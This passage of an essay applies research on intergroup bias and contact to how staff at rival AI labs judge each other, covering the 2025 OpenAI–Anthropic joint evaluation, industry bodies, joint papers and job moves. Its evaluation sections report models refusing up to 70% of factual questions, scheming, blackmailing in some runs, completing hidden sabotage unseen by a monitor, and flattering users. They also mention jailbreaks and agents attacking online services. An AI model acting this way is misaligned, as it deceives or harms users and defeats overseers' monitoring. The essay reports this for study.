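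In Lowe's cricket leagues, sharing a team helped about as much when teammates competed for pay as when they did not. If conflicting interests fully explained favoritism, it should have helped less when they competed. However, small payments in a month-long league are a weak test of what happens when people's savings and careers are at stake.

Sherif's view was more moderate than the usual summary of it. He called the relation between the groups' goals the "limiting" condition, but accepted that leadership, norms and individual experience also matter. At camp, the groups' goals limited whom the boys would follow. Craig, the Eagles' first leader, lost his position after he walked away from a losing tug-of-war. His successor, Mason, wanted to keep the groups apart near the end, and his friends followed him less and less. If labs are similar, staff may not follow executives who praise a rival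 during a race. This is a problem for the proposal that leaders should build a relationship between the two groups.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

Both views predict that staff will favor their own lab, so a survey that finds favoritism cannot show which view is right. The observations in the table could, but no one appears to have made them at frontier labs.

| Observation | If competing interests produce the favoritism | If group identity produces it |
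|---|---|---|
| Two labs that have worked together release rival models in the same week | Staff who did the joint work go back to judging the other lab harshly | They keep most of their good opinion of it |
| Staff sell their shares but keep their jobs | Favoritism falls soon after the sale | It hardly changes |
| A researcher moves to a university but keeps her shares | She goes on favoring her old lab | Her favoritism fades as she comes to feel like an academic |
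| Staff judge a lab whose products don't compete with theirs | They show little favoritism | They still show some |
| A new law makes every lab pay for any lab's accident | Staff judge rivals more fairly whether or not they feel like one group | Only those who come to feel like one group do |

The most obvious test is whether goodwill between two safety teams survives when their labs release competing models, which happens often enough to make the test practical. If goodwill survived a hard-fought launch, that would be good evidence against the view that building a shared identity fails while interests conflict. If it collapsed, the result would fit both explanations, because a launch also keeps reminding people which company they work for, and identity theorists would expect that to make them think of themselves as members of their own lab again.

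The last row has a similar weakness in reverse. The agent incidents of 2026 gave labs a kind of shared fate, and staff at different labs may have grown kinder to each other since. Without also surveying them on whether they had come to feel like one group, nobody could tell whether the common danger changed their interests or their identity.

Selling shares is probably the best test, because it changes what a person stands to gain while her colleagues, work and employer stay the same. But people who sell may already be losing faith in the company, which would also reduce their favoritism. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing how a lab's whole staff, including those who kept their shares, graded incident reports before and after the date the lab first let all of them sell.

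## The case that a shared safety identity shuts out outsiders

Even if joint work made lab staff fairer to each other, it could make them less fair to everyone else. When people come to see former rivals as part of their own group, they favor those rivals too, but the group still has outsiders. For staff at frontier labs, these could include regulators, academics, smaller developers, Chinese labs and the public.

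Rivalry between labs is useful to some of these outsiders. If a regulator criticizes one of five labs for noticing an incident too late, staff at that lab may dismiss the criticism, but staff at the other four have little reason to defend a competitor. If staff at all five come to see themselves as one group, the regulator may face five defensive labs instead of one. Staff who overrated both labs, like those at Lab A after recategorization, would also find an accurate outside grade harsh.

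Outsiders could lose out even if nobody disliked them. For example, staff might have to choose between a small developer's account of a failure and a market leader's conflicting account.

### East Germans, West Germans and everyone else

After German reunification, East and West Germans could see themselves as one group. In *Is There any Scapegoat Around?*, Kessler and Mummendey surveyed East Germans three times, with West Germans for comparison. Thinking in terms of East and West increased conflict between the two groups, and thinking of themselves as Germans increased their conflict with outsiders. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel (2009), in *Cooperation and Conflict within Groups*, cite the study as a case where stressing a common identity improved relations between East and West Germans but was accompanied by more bias against people from other European nations.

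This is decent evidence that a larger identity can redirect bias against people outside the larger group, although the identities were not randomly assigned. People with a national identity can also compare themselves with familiar foreigners, while it is less obvious whom safety researchers would compare themselves with. That depends on which larger group they have in mind, and joint work could encourage them to identify with any of several.

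| What staff come to see themselves as | Who belongs | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| People who work on AI safety | Safety staff at any lab, academics, outside evaluators, government testers | People who don't share the field's concerns or methods |
| People at the frontier labs | All staff of the leading companies | Regulators, academics, smaller developers |
| The American AI industry | US companies and the officials who support them | Chinese labs, including their safety researchers |

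Only the first of these is a field-wide safety identity. The organizers of a joint project could hope to build it but strengthen one of the others instead, particularly if every participant works for a large American company.

### The irony of harmony

A shared identity may also harm the weaker members of the larger group. The psychologists Tamar Saguy, Nicole Tausch, John Dovidio and Felicia Pratto studied this in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). In their experiment, one group of three had the power to divide ten course credits between itself and another group of three. Before it did so, the two groups talked about either what they had in common or how they differed.

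*The Irony of Harmony*, a summary by the study's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports that students in the powerless groups who had talked about common ground liked the other group more, paid less attention to the inequality, and expected a fairer split. They didn't get one, because the groups in charge favored themselves after either kind of conversation.

*Social Harmony versus Social Change?* (Dovidio, 2010) reports that the type of conversation predicted the powerless students' expectations with a coefficient of 0.67. The coefficient fell to -0.01 once the analysis accounted for how much they liked the other group and how much they noticed the inequality. The friendly talk therefore seems to have raised their expectations by changing those two things, though the experimenters only measured them and did not directly control them.

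A small developer might have a similar experience on a joint evaluation with a market leader that decides who gets access to which models and when to publish. After two pleasant weeks, its engineers might stop asking for a written agreement because they assume the leader will be fair. If the leader is no fairer than the students with the credits, the friendlier relationship has made the small developer worse at judging its partner. This extrapolates a long way from a short meeting between students, and companies also have lawyers, who would not have spent those weeks working with the leader's staff.

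The second study was a survey of Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends thought better of Jews and saw them as fairer to Arabs, but were less inclined to support social change. The survey can't show whether the friendships or the attitudes came first, since Arabs who see less injustice may make Jewish friends more easily.

Powerful groups also seem to prefer the kind of conversation that has this effect. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel describe an earlier experiment in which students in a powerful group wanted to talk about common ground more than about the difference in power, while students in the weaker group wanted to talk about both equally. The researchers found a similar pattern among higher-status Ashkenazi and lower-status Mizrahi Jews in Israel. If labs are similar, staff at the market leaders would be content to spend a workshop on the dangers everyone faces, but staff at smaller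 companies would also want to discuss who writes the tests and who can afford to run them.

In *Included but invisible?*, Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues (2016) argue that stressing what groups share can hold back efforts to deal with inequality, whether or not anyone intends it to. Gaertner and Dovidio developed the common ingroup identity model, so this criticism comes from its proponents.

### How much harmony costs

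Later research suggests that the effect on disadvantaged groups is small. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* combines 98 studies of 213,085 members of such groups. People with more contact perceived slightly less injustice, with a correlation of -0.07, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in perceived injustice. Contact had similar correlations with collective action (-0.06) and support for policies to repair past injustice (-0.07). Depending on the outcome, 25% to 36% of the studies found a correlation in the opposite direction.

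Friendly contact may not be the cause of this small average effect. Unpleasant encounters were associated with more support for change, and once the analysis accounted for them, friendly contact was no longer associated with the outcomes. People with many good experiences of the other group may have fewer bad ones to protest about.

The result also depends on what researchers ask. According to *A large-scale test of the link between intergroup contact and support* (2020), contact was associated with greater willingness to work in solidarity among both advantaged and disadvantaged people. So joint work seems unlikely to silence smaller labs merely by being friendly. The experiment does show how this could happen when one side controls something the other needs and nobody talks about that imbalance.

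### Sharing information about copied models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have acted together against outsiders. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report, said the three labs had begun sharing information to catch competitors who were copying their models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but copying a rival's model this way violates the rival's terms of service.

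The three labs hope that sharing information will help them detect the copying, identify who is behind it and block them, much as cybersecurity firms exchange data about attacks. A copier that spread its requests across all three might look like an ordinary customer to each. OpenAI confirmed its part in the effort, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so most of the details come from unnamed sources.

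The effort fits the objection in some ways. Competitors used a joint body to protect themselves from companies outside it, and their public statements set US labs apart from Chinese companies. OpenAI told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". Anthropic had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from using its chatbot, Claude, and in February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude.

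But the labs had a simpler, commercial reason to cooperate. US officials estimated that unauthorized distillation costs the American labs billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person familiar with the findings. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the effort as defending the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models, which companies such as Pinterest and Airbnb had been trying out. Labs might cooperate against a shared commercial threat without their staff coming to feel like one group.

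Commercial interest also explains who works with whom better than national loyalty does. While the labs were complaining about Chinese copying, prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models, Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Even the information sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to tell each other. This case seems to show little beyond a common commercial interest, and nobody has reported how the staff who did the work felt about one another.

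Cooperation that starts from a common interest could still create a shared identity later, as the boys at Robbers Cave grew friendlier over several tasks that neither group could manage alone. That identity would probably be that of the American AI industry. The US government supports the effort, and President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a center where companies could exchange such information. By September, US companies were warning the authorities about more sophisticated attempts at distillation, and China was threatening countermeasures (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). A safety researcher who came to see the dispute as one between two countries might trust researchers at rival American labs more and careful researchers in Beijing less.

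### When safety rules suit the largest companies

Smaller developers have reason to worry when the largest companies agree on safety rules, because a rule can protect the companies that propose it. If required audits cost $50 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of its revenue on them, while a developer with $200 million spends 25%. The smaller developer may go out of business even if the rule treats everyone alike and the companies that proposed it sincerely wanted safer models.

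Other rules would have the opposite effect. A ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI proposed, would stop the leaders first and let smaller developers catch up. Whether a rule shuts out competitors depends on its cost and whom it restricts, so the intentions behind it are a poor guide. A shared identity matters earlier, when people decide whose problems to consider. Staff who meet only people from other large labs may never hear what an audit costs a company with thirty employees.

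Antitrust law protects outsiders in a different way, by generally forbidding competitors to agree to limit what they sell. Such agreements hurt customers, and a joint promise to delay stronger models looks a lot like one. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Business Today reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver that would let AI companies coordinate on safety without antitrust risk. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies could work together on safety without a waiver.

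A waiver would remove some of outsiders' protection, but it would require a public decision, with limits that smaller companies and consumer groups could contest. If the labs go ahead without one, the law stays in force, but their own lawyers decide in private what it permits until someone challenges them. A request for a waiver is therefore weak evidence that the labs are uniting against outsiders.

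The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the same three labs plan a standards body without government oversight. This looks more like an attempt to keep regulators out, but the government may be absent because it didn't want to take part. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that they would have to create such a body without relying on the US government to lead, and Trump had dismissed the labs' safety concerns as a hoax.

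### Whether the field can include its critics

Supporters of a shared identity can reply that if staff define the larger group by safety work, it can include people outside the labs, such as academics, government testers, and the independent evaluators whom Anthropic has admitted and OpenAI has promised to admit.

*Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups* (Frisch, Sebben and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for this. It analyzed surveys of 2,304 members of advantaged ethnic and religious groups in 12 countries. Those who saw their own group and the disadvantaged one as distinct parts of a larger whole tended to support equality more. So did those who had felt accepted in their contact with the disadvantaged group, though neither factor strengthened the other's link to support for equality. If this carries over to AI labs, staff at the market leaders might accept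 rules that help smaller developers, provided they see the field as made up of distinct groups.

But admitting critics to the group may also make them less critical. An evaluator who spends months inside a lab depends on it for access and makes friends there. Like the students who expected a fair share of the credits, she may begin to assume that the lab will fix its problems, and so stop pressing it to. This would be a mild form of regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the industry they oversee.

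Saguy and her colleagues recommend that groups discuss both what they share and how unequal they are. An evaluator could apply this by settling at the start who controls access to the models and whether she can publish without the lab's approval. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel add that disagreement can help the larger group. They cite an experiment by Troyer and Youngreen in which groups had more creative ideas when members criticized each other's ideas but not the people who proposed them.

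The threat from outside may also be real. The American labs say that distilled models often lack safeguards, such as those that stop a user from making a deadly pathogen. The labs have not shown how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, but a model without safeguards is dangerous however its developer made it, including to people in China. Staff who worry about this aren't necessarily prejudiced against outsiders.

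Staff reactions to different models would show which motive matters most. If they care about safeguards, they should object just as much to an American model without them as to a Chinese one. If they care about lost sales, they should object to a well-protected copy that takes their customers. If a shared identity is at work, they should judge a Chinese copy more harshly than an American one even when the safeguards and the lost sales are the same.

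A similar experiment could test whether joint work makes lab staff side with each other against regulators. Researchers could show staff one criticism of a rival lab, telling some that it came from a regulator and others that it came from a researcher at a third lab. If the objection is right, staff who had done more joint work would be more inclined to dismiss the regulator's version. No one appears to have published such a study.

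## What contact cross-lab work creates

Contact can change how staff judge a rival lab only if they deal with its people, and the terms on which they meet also matter. Staff at frontier labs meet mainly through joint evaluations, industry bodies, conferences, joint papers and job changes. No one appears to have surveyed them on how well they got to know each other, so the evidence consists of the labs' own accounts, press reports and statements by a few individuals.

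### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Both labs published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first major one of its kind between labs. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives Anthropic's account.

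OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each lab also ran the same tests on its own models for comparison and switched off some of the safety filters around its models so they would not block the other lab's tests.

One of the four areas OpenAI tested was whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to get around them. In one test, the instructions contained a password that the model had to keep secret, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all kept it every time. The Claude models did better than any of OpenAI's when a user's requests conflicted with the developer's rules. However, OpenAI's testers had found those requests by attacking particular models, so the test may have missed weaknesses in the Claude models.

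The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini on the main test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to give forbidden answers. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, when a prompt asked how a landlord could hide his discrimination, Opus 4 listed lawful grounds for choosing tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude.

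The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions when they had no web access. When OpenAI asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models did, but it also made up more. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each to see how often a model would scheme, for instance by breaking a promise to a supervisor or claiming to have finished an impossible job. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often, and there was almost no difference between the two companies.

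Anthropic had one version of Claude play difficult users in invented situations and another score about 1,250 of the resulting conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too easily. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini "aligned as well or better than our own models overall", although elsewhere they count o4-mini among the models that did worse on many measures. o3 refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of scenarios, which Anthropic had to modify for the reasoning models, o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

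| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Where the rival's models did better | Keeping to the developer's instructions | o3 on sycophancy and, in most tests, on refusing to help with harm; less success at hidden sabotage |
| Where the lab's own models did better | More correct answers and fewer refusals on factual questions; slightly better scores on jailbreaks, mostly because of grading errors | Less help with harmful requests than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; fewer needless refusals than o3 |
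| Main limit the lab admitted | It had developed many of the tests by attacking its own models | OpenAI's models had to use tools through a text format built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made errors with it in about 6% of conversations |

Anthropic tested hidden sabotage by checking whether a model could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, and the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of this gap to Anthropic's tools, which did not preserve the OpenAI models' reasoning from one step to the next. Both labs warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

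### Whether the testers judged fairly

Each lab published results in which the competitor's models did better than its own. OpenAI's staff also looked for grading errors that had favored their own models. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's newest models were a bigger change from the ones tested than Anthropic's own updates were. This is fairly weak evidence of impartial judgment, because each lab knew that the other was about to publish, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings. A lab that reported only its rival's failures could have expected the same treatment in return. It is also unknown what the testers told their colleagues in private.

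The grading raises a different problem, because a test can favor the home lab's models even when the people running it are fair. The Claude model that scored Anthropic's tests was not told which company's model it was scoring, except in rare cases where a model named itself. This resembles taking the lab's name off an incident report. The grader could still favor Anthropic's models if it prefers answers written the way Claude writes them. OpenAI's grader had a similar fault, since it counted a tactful redirection as a failure and the Claude models redirected more often.

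OpenAI's report on the factual questions may be an example of in-group projection. OpenAI said that it preferred a refusal to a wrong answer when a model was unsure, which would make the Claude models' caution a strength. It credited them with recognizing their uncertainty but objected that so many refusals limited their usefulness. Staff whose own models answer more freely might well give usefulness more weight. They might also be right, since a model that refuses 70% of factual questions isn't much help with them.

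### How much contact the testing involved

The exercise seems to have involved little contact between the labs. The eight people who signed Anthropic's report thanked three people at OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organization Apollo Research for arranging it. Neither lab described a mixed team. Each tested the other's models through the public API with its own tools and wrote its own report. This is close to the control condition in Gaertner and colleagues' 1989 experiment, the condition that produced the most bias.

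The two labs had equal status in the project, since each tested the other on the same terms. They shared a goal in a loose sense, but to finish its own report, each needed the other only to switch off the filters. If ten people on each side took part and each company had two thousand employees, only one employee in two hundred would have had any contact through the project, and some of those ten may have exchanged only a few emails.

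The labs also drew lessons that would make future testing easier but reduce contact between their researchers. OpenAI wanted more standardized testing tools. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organizing and require experience with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would scale better. It probably would, but researchers can use another lab's published tests without meeting the people who wrote them.

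### The quarrel over access to Claude

In early August 2025, between the testing and the publication of the results, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Within a week of the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released GPT-5.

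These events come close to a natural test of whether goodwill between two safety teams survives when their employers release competing models, and the public signs are that it did. The labs published their results together three weeks later and thanked each other. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who helped arrange the exercise, told TechCrunch that the dispute over access was unrelated and that he expected competition to stay fierce. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the report, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

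But two polite interviews don't measure how researchers feel about the other lab. Zaremba and Carlini had also chosen to do the joint work, so they were probably well disposed toward the other lab from the start. The dispute does suggest that good relations between safety teams have little effect on how their companies treat each other in business. The contact studies would roughly predict this, since goodwill toward the people one meets often doesn't spread to the rest of their group.

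### Whether the labs repeated it

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second exercise by December 2026. They came close to agreeing on one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement that would give each company access to the other's commercial models and bar it from keeping the other's data.

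Rai describes the talks as ongoing. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* says it was unclear whether the labs had finalized the agreement before OpenAI's run of security incidents, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and attacked the software service RubyGems. The safest reading is that the labs were discussing a deal, but nobody outside the companies has shown that they signed it.

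The agreement would have excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September that competing labs test each other's models before release. Testing before release would do more for safety, because testers could find a problem before the public did. It would also require more contact between labs. A lab would be unlikely to give a competitor an unreleased model unless people on both sides talked regularly and trusted each other, whereas access to a public model only requires an account.

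### The Frontier Model Forum

Testing brought two labs together for a few weeks, but the Frontier Model Forum is permanent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its members agreed to share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

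The members' technical experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what companies could share and how to protect them legally. Meanwhile, the Forum tried smaller exchanges. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models and when OpenAI published reports on people who misuse its systems.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had since shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Three labs later used the Forum to exchange information about Chinese companies copying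 their models.

The Forum meets some of Allport's conditions well. Its members share a goal, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, and executives at every member company have approved the work. Its mandate and agreement apply to all members, although the largest companies probably have more to share. Developing guidance together requires cooperation and probably gives participants the best chance to get to know each other.

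But few people do it, and the Forum does not publish how many or how often they meet. The exchanges are also confidential, which limits their effect on everyone else. Suppose a rival lab warns the Forum about a new jailbreak, and the security team at our researcher's lab fixes the weakness. She will probably never learn that the rival's warning prompted the fix, so the warning is unlikely to improve her opinion of the rival.

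The agreement also leaves out most of what the researcher would need to judge the two incident reports fairly. It covers flaws, threats and capabilities, but not how a company responded when one of its agents deleted the wrong files, or why its monitoring took two days to detect the deletion. The Forum mentions incident reporting only as a related channel that may emerge, and wants its own work to be compatible with it. If she knew how the other lab had handled its incident, she might excuse it for the same reasons she excuses her own lab.

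### The planned Standards Authority

The three labs that cooperated against copying have planned a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the plan with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

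*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the labs first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The planned authority would write rules on how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and which outside auditors qualify to check them. Nobody had said how it would enforce these rules. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, about leading it. The companies were also considering whether the authority should test models itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination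 on safety standards, so Meta, one of the largest developers, might stay out.

An October 2026 report that the authority had already launched was probably wrong. The Information had reported in late September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. On December 2, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reviewed the labs' calls for regulation since September and found "no new laws, no real enforcement". It mentioned a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House, but no new authority. The article could have left out a launch, but one by three of the most powerful AI companies would have been hard to miss, and none of them appears to have announced one by early December.

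The voluntary accord is a separate arrangement, and the October report may have confused the two. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed it in September and met administration officials again on December 3. According to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they committed to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. These commitments require each company to deal with the government and its auditor, but they give its safety staff no particular reason to deal with safety staff at other labs.

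How much contact the Standards Authority would create depends on whether it uses permanent inspectors or borrows staff from the member companies, which the companies had not announced. Permanent inspectors would get to know every lab, but the labs' staff would mostly get to know the inspectors. If the Authority borrows staff to inspect each other's companies, as the nuclear operators' institute does, a researcher from one lab might spend weeks inside another. This would be the closest contact that any of these bodies has proposed. She would meet the people who run a rival's training and monitoring as well as its safety specialists, who are the most likely to seem unrepresentative of their lab.

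The labs' worries about secrecy make such an exchange unlikely. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed in principle to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that both labs feared these evaluators could carry confidential information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and forbidding an evaluator placed at one lab to work at another at the same time. Someone who worked at several labs would link them, so the second rule would reduce contact to protect trade secrets. If labs hesitate to share an independent evaluator, they will probably hesitate much more to let in a competitor's engineer.

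Allport's last condition was support from authorities and law, which industry bodies have only in part. Executives support them, and in September King Charles brought the heads of frontier labs together for a summit at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to Fladgate. But the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new rules. His agency enforces that law, so the labs' lawyers will want fewer meetings between labs, with a lawyer present.

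### Conferences and joint papers

Researchers from different labs meet most openly at conferences. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, drew more than 16,000 people to Vancouver in 2024. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, runs invitation-only workshops on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One in Vienna in July 2024 had over a hundred participants from companies, universities, governments and non-profits, few enough that most of them could meet most of the others.

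Conferences come fairly close to giving attendees equal status, because people judge a talk more by its results than by the speaker's employer. But attendees don't need to cooperate, and their common goal is vague. The main advantage of conferences is repeated contact, which friendship needs. Two researchers from rival labs who talk for two hours at each of three events a year will have talked for 30 hours after five years. That is far more than the one-hour median in Lowe's sample of contact experiments, but far less than the thousand hours Norwegian recruits spent in shared rooms, which had small effects. Organizers count attendees but don't track who talks to whom, so nobody knows how typical such a friendship is.

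Writing a paper together requires more of people. The best-known joint paper by safety researchers is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and 39 others. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute, universities and several non-profits. Reasoning models write out their steps in ordinary language, and the group argued that reading these steps can reveal when a model intends to misbehave. New training methods could make models reason in ways that people cannot read, so the group asked developers to consider this risk when deciding how to train and deploy their models. OpenAI's report on the joint evaluation cited the paper and used the method, printing parts of o3's and Opus 4's reasoning from runs in which they had schemed.

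Preserving readable reasoning is a common goal in Sherif's strict sense, because no lab can secure it alone. A lab that gave it up for a faster model might gain an advantage, so each lab has a reason to preserve it only if the others do too. The paper also presents one set of conclusions under a shared list of names, which makes it much closer to the merged groups of 1989 than the two reports on the joint evaluation are. But a position paper does not need much teamwork, and many of the 41 authors probably read a draft, suggested changes and agreed to sign.

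A smaller paper from October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, probably involved closer contact. Its 14 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and similar tricks and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They had to agree on methods and attacks and combine their results, so they depended on each other much more than people who comment on a draft do. The first two authors, Milad Nasr of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, had earlier worked together at Google DeepMind. Their working relationship, and perhaps a friendship, seems to have survived their moves to competing labs.

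The same people appear repeatedly in these projects. Carlini also signed Anthropic's report on the joint evaluation, and Kai Xiao, who helped arrange the evaluation at OpenAI, is an author of *The Attacker Moves Second*. Zaremba, Hobbhahn and Ethan Perez of Anthropic all took part in the evaluation and signed the paper on readable reasoning, which Samuel Bowman, the first author of Anthropic's report, publicly endorsed. So a small group does seem to meet often enough, over several years and projects, to form something like the village in Lowe's cricket study. If a field-wide safety identity exists, it probably exists among them.

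That also limits how much one can conclude about other lab employees. These people are senior, well known outside their companies and free to choose their collaborators, and most lab employees are none of these. There seems to be no published count of how many safety papers have authors from two or more frontier labs, or of what share of safety staff have written one. Such a count would be fairly easy to make from public author lists, although each author would have to be matched to their employer at the time. It would show how common joint work is, but not how it affects anyone's judgment.

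### Moves between labs

A researcher who moves to a rival lab has more contact with its staff than any joint project could provide. She works with them every day, on shared goals, with the company's full support. If the contact hypothesis is right, contact should have its strongest effect in this case.

Hiring someone from another lab may not improve her new colleagues' opinion of that lab. Contact improves opinions of a group mainly when the person met seems typical of it, and leaving a lab makes a person seem untypical. Her new colleagues can easily conclude that she was too careful or too honest to stay, which raises their opinion of her and lowers their opinion of the lab she left. She may also complain about her old lab, as people who leave a job often do.

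Two people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 described OpenAI's commitment to safety very differently. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, which OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in. Anthropic's staff could have come away with opposite views of OpenAI depending on which of the two they listened to. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months and later joined a third company, Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 he endorsed the paper on readable reasoning, alongside Bowman. He seems to have kept good relations with both former employers, which is encouraging,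 though this was probably easier for him than for most because he is unusually respected and helped found OpenAI.

Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and left Anthropic in September 2026. He has spoken of "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", which most naturally describes how people at Anthropic saw their competitor. If that is what he meant, his account is firsthand, comes from someone who could compare the two companies, and agrees with Zarkesh's description of colleagues who needed OpenAI to be bad. But both men had decided to leave Anthropic, and people who leave may remember a workplace's faults better than its virtues. "Excessive" also implies that some suspicion was reasonable, and separating the reasonable part from the excess would require comparing what staff believed with what OpenAI had done.

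Anthropic ought to know OpenAI better than any other lab does. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and others have followed since. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If former employees made their new colleagues fairer to the lab they had left, Anthropic's staff should have been particularly fair to OpenAI, but Coxon and Zarkesh describe something closer to the opposite.

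There are at least two possible explanations for this. Anthropic's staff may have heard mostly from OpenAI's critics, because some people who joined from OpenAI had left over disagreements with it. Or those criticisms may be accurate, and Anthropic's staff know something that outsiders do not. The lopsided ratio also means that OpenAI has had few people who could explain Anthropic from the inside. SignalFire's figures give only a ratio from one period, so they do not show how many people moved, how many of them worked on safety, or whether the pattern held in 2026.

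Moves between labs could still help through the friendships people keep with former colleagues. When a researcher joins a competitor, her old teammates have someone there whom they came to trust before she worked for a rival. She must keep both employers' secrets, so she and her friends can't discuss what they most need to know about each other's labs. But if she tells an old teammate that her new lab takes incidents seriously, he has a better reason to believe her than to believe a press release.

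### Friends who are also recruits

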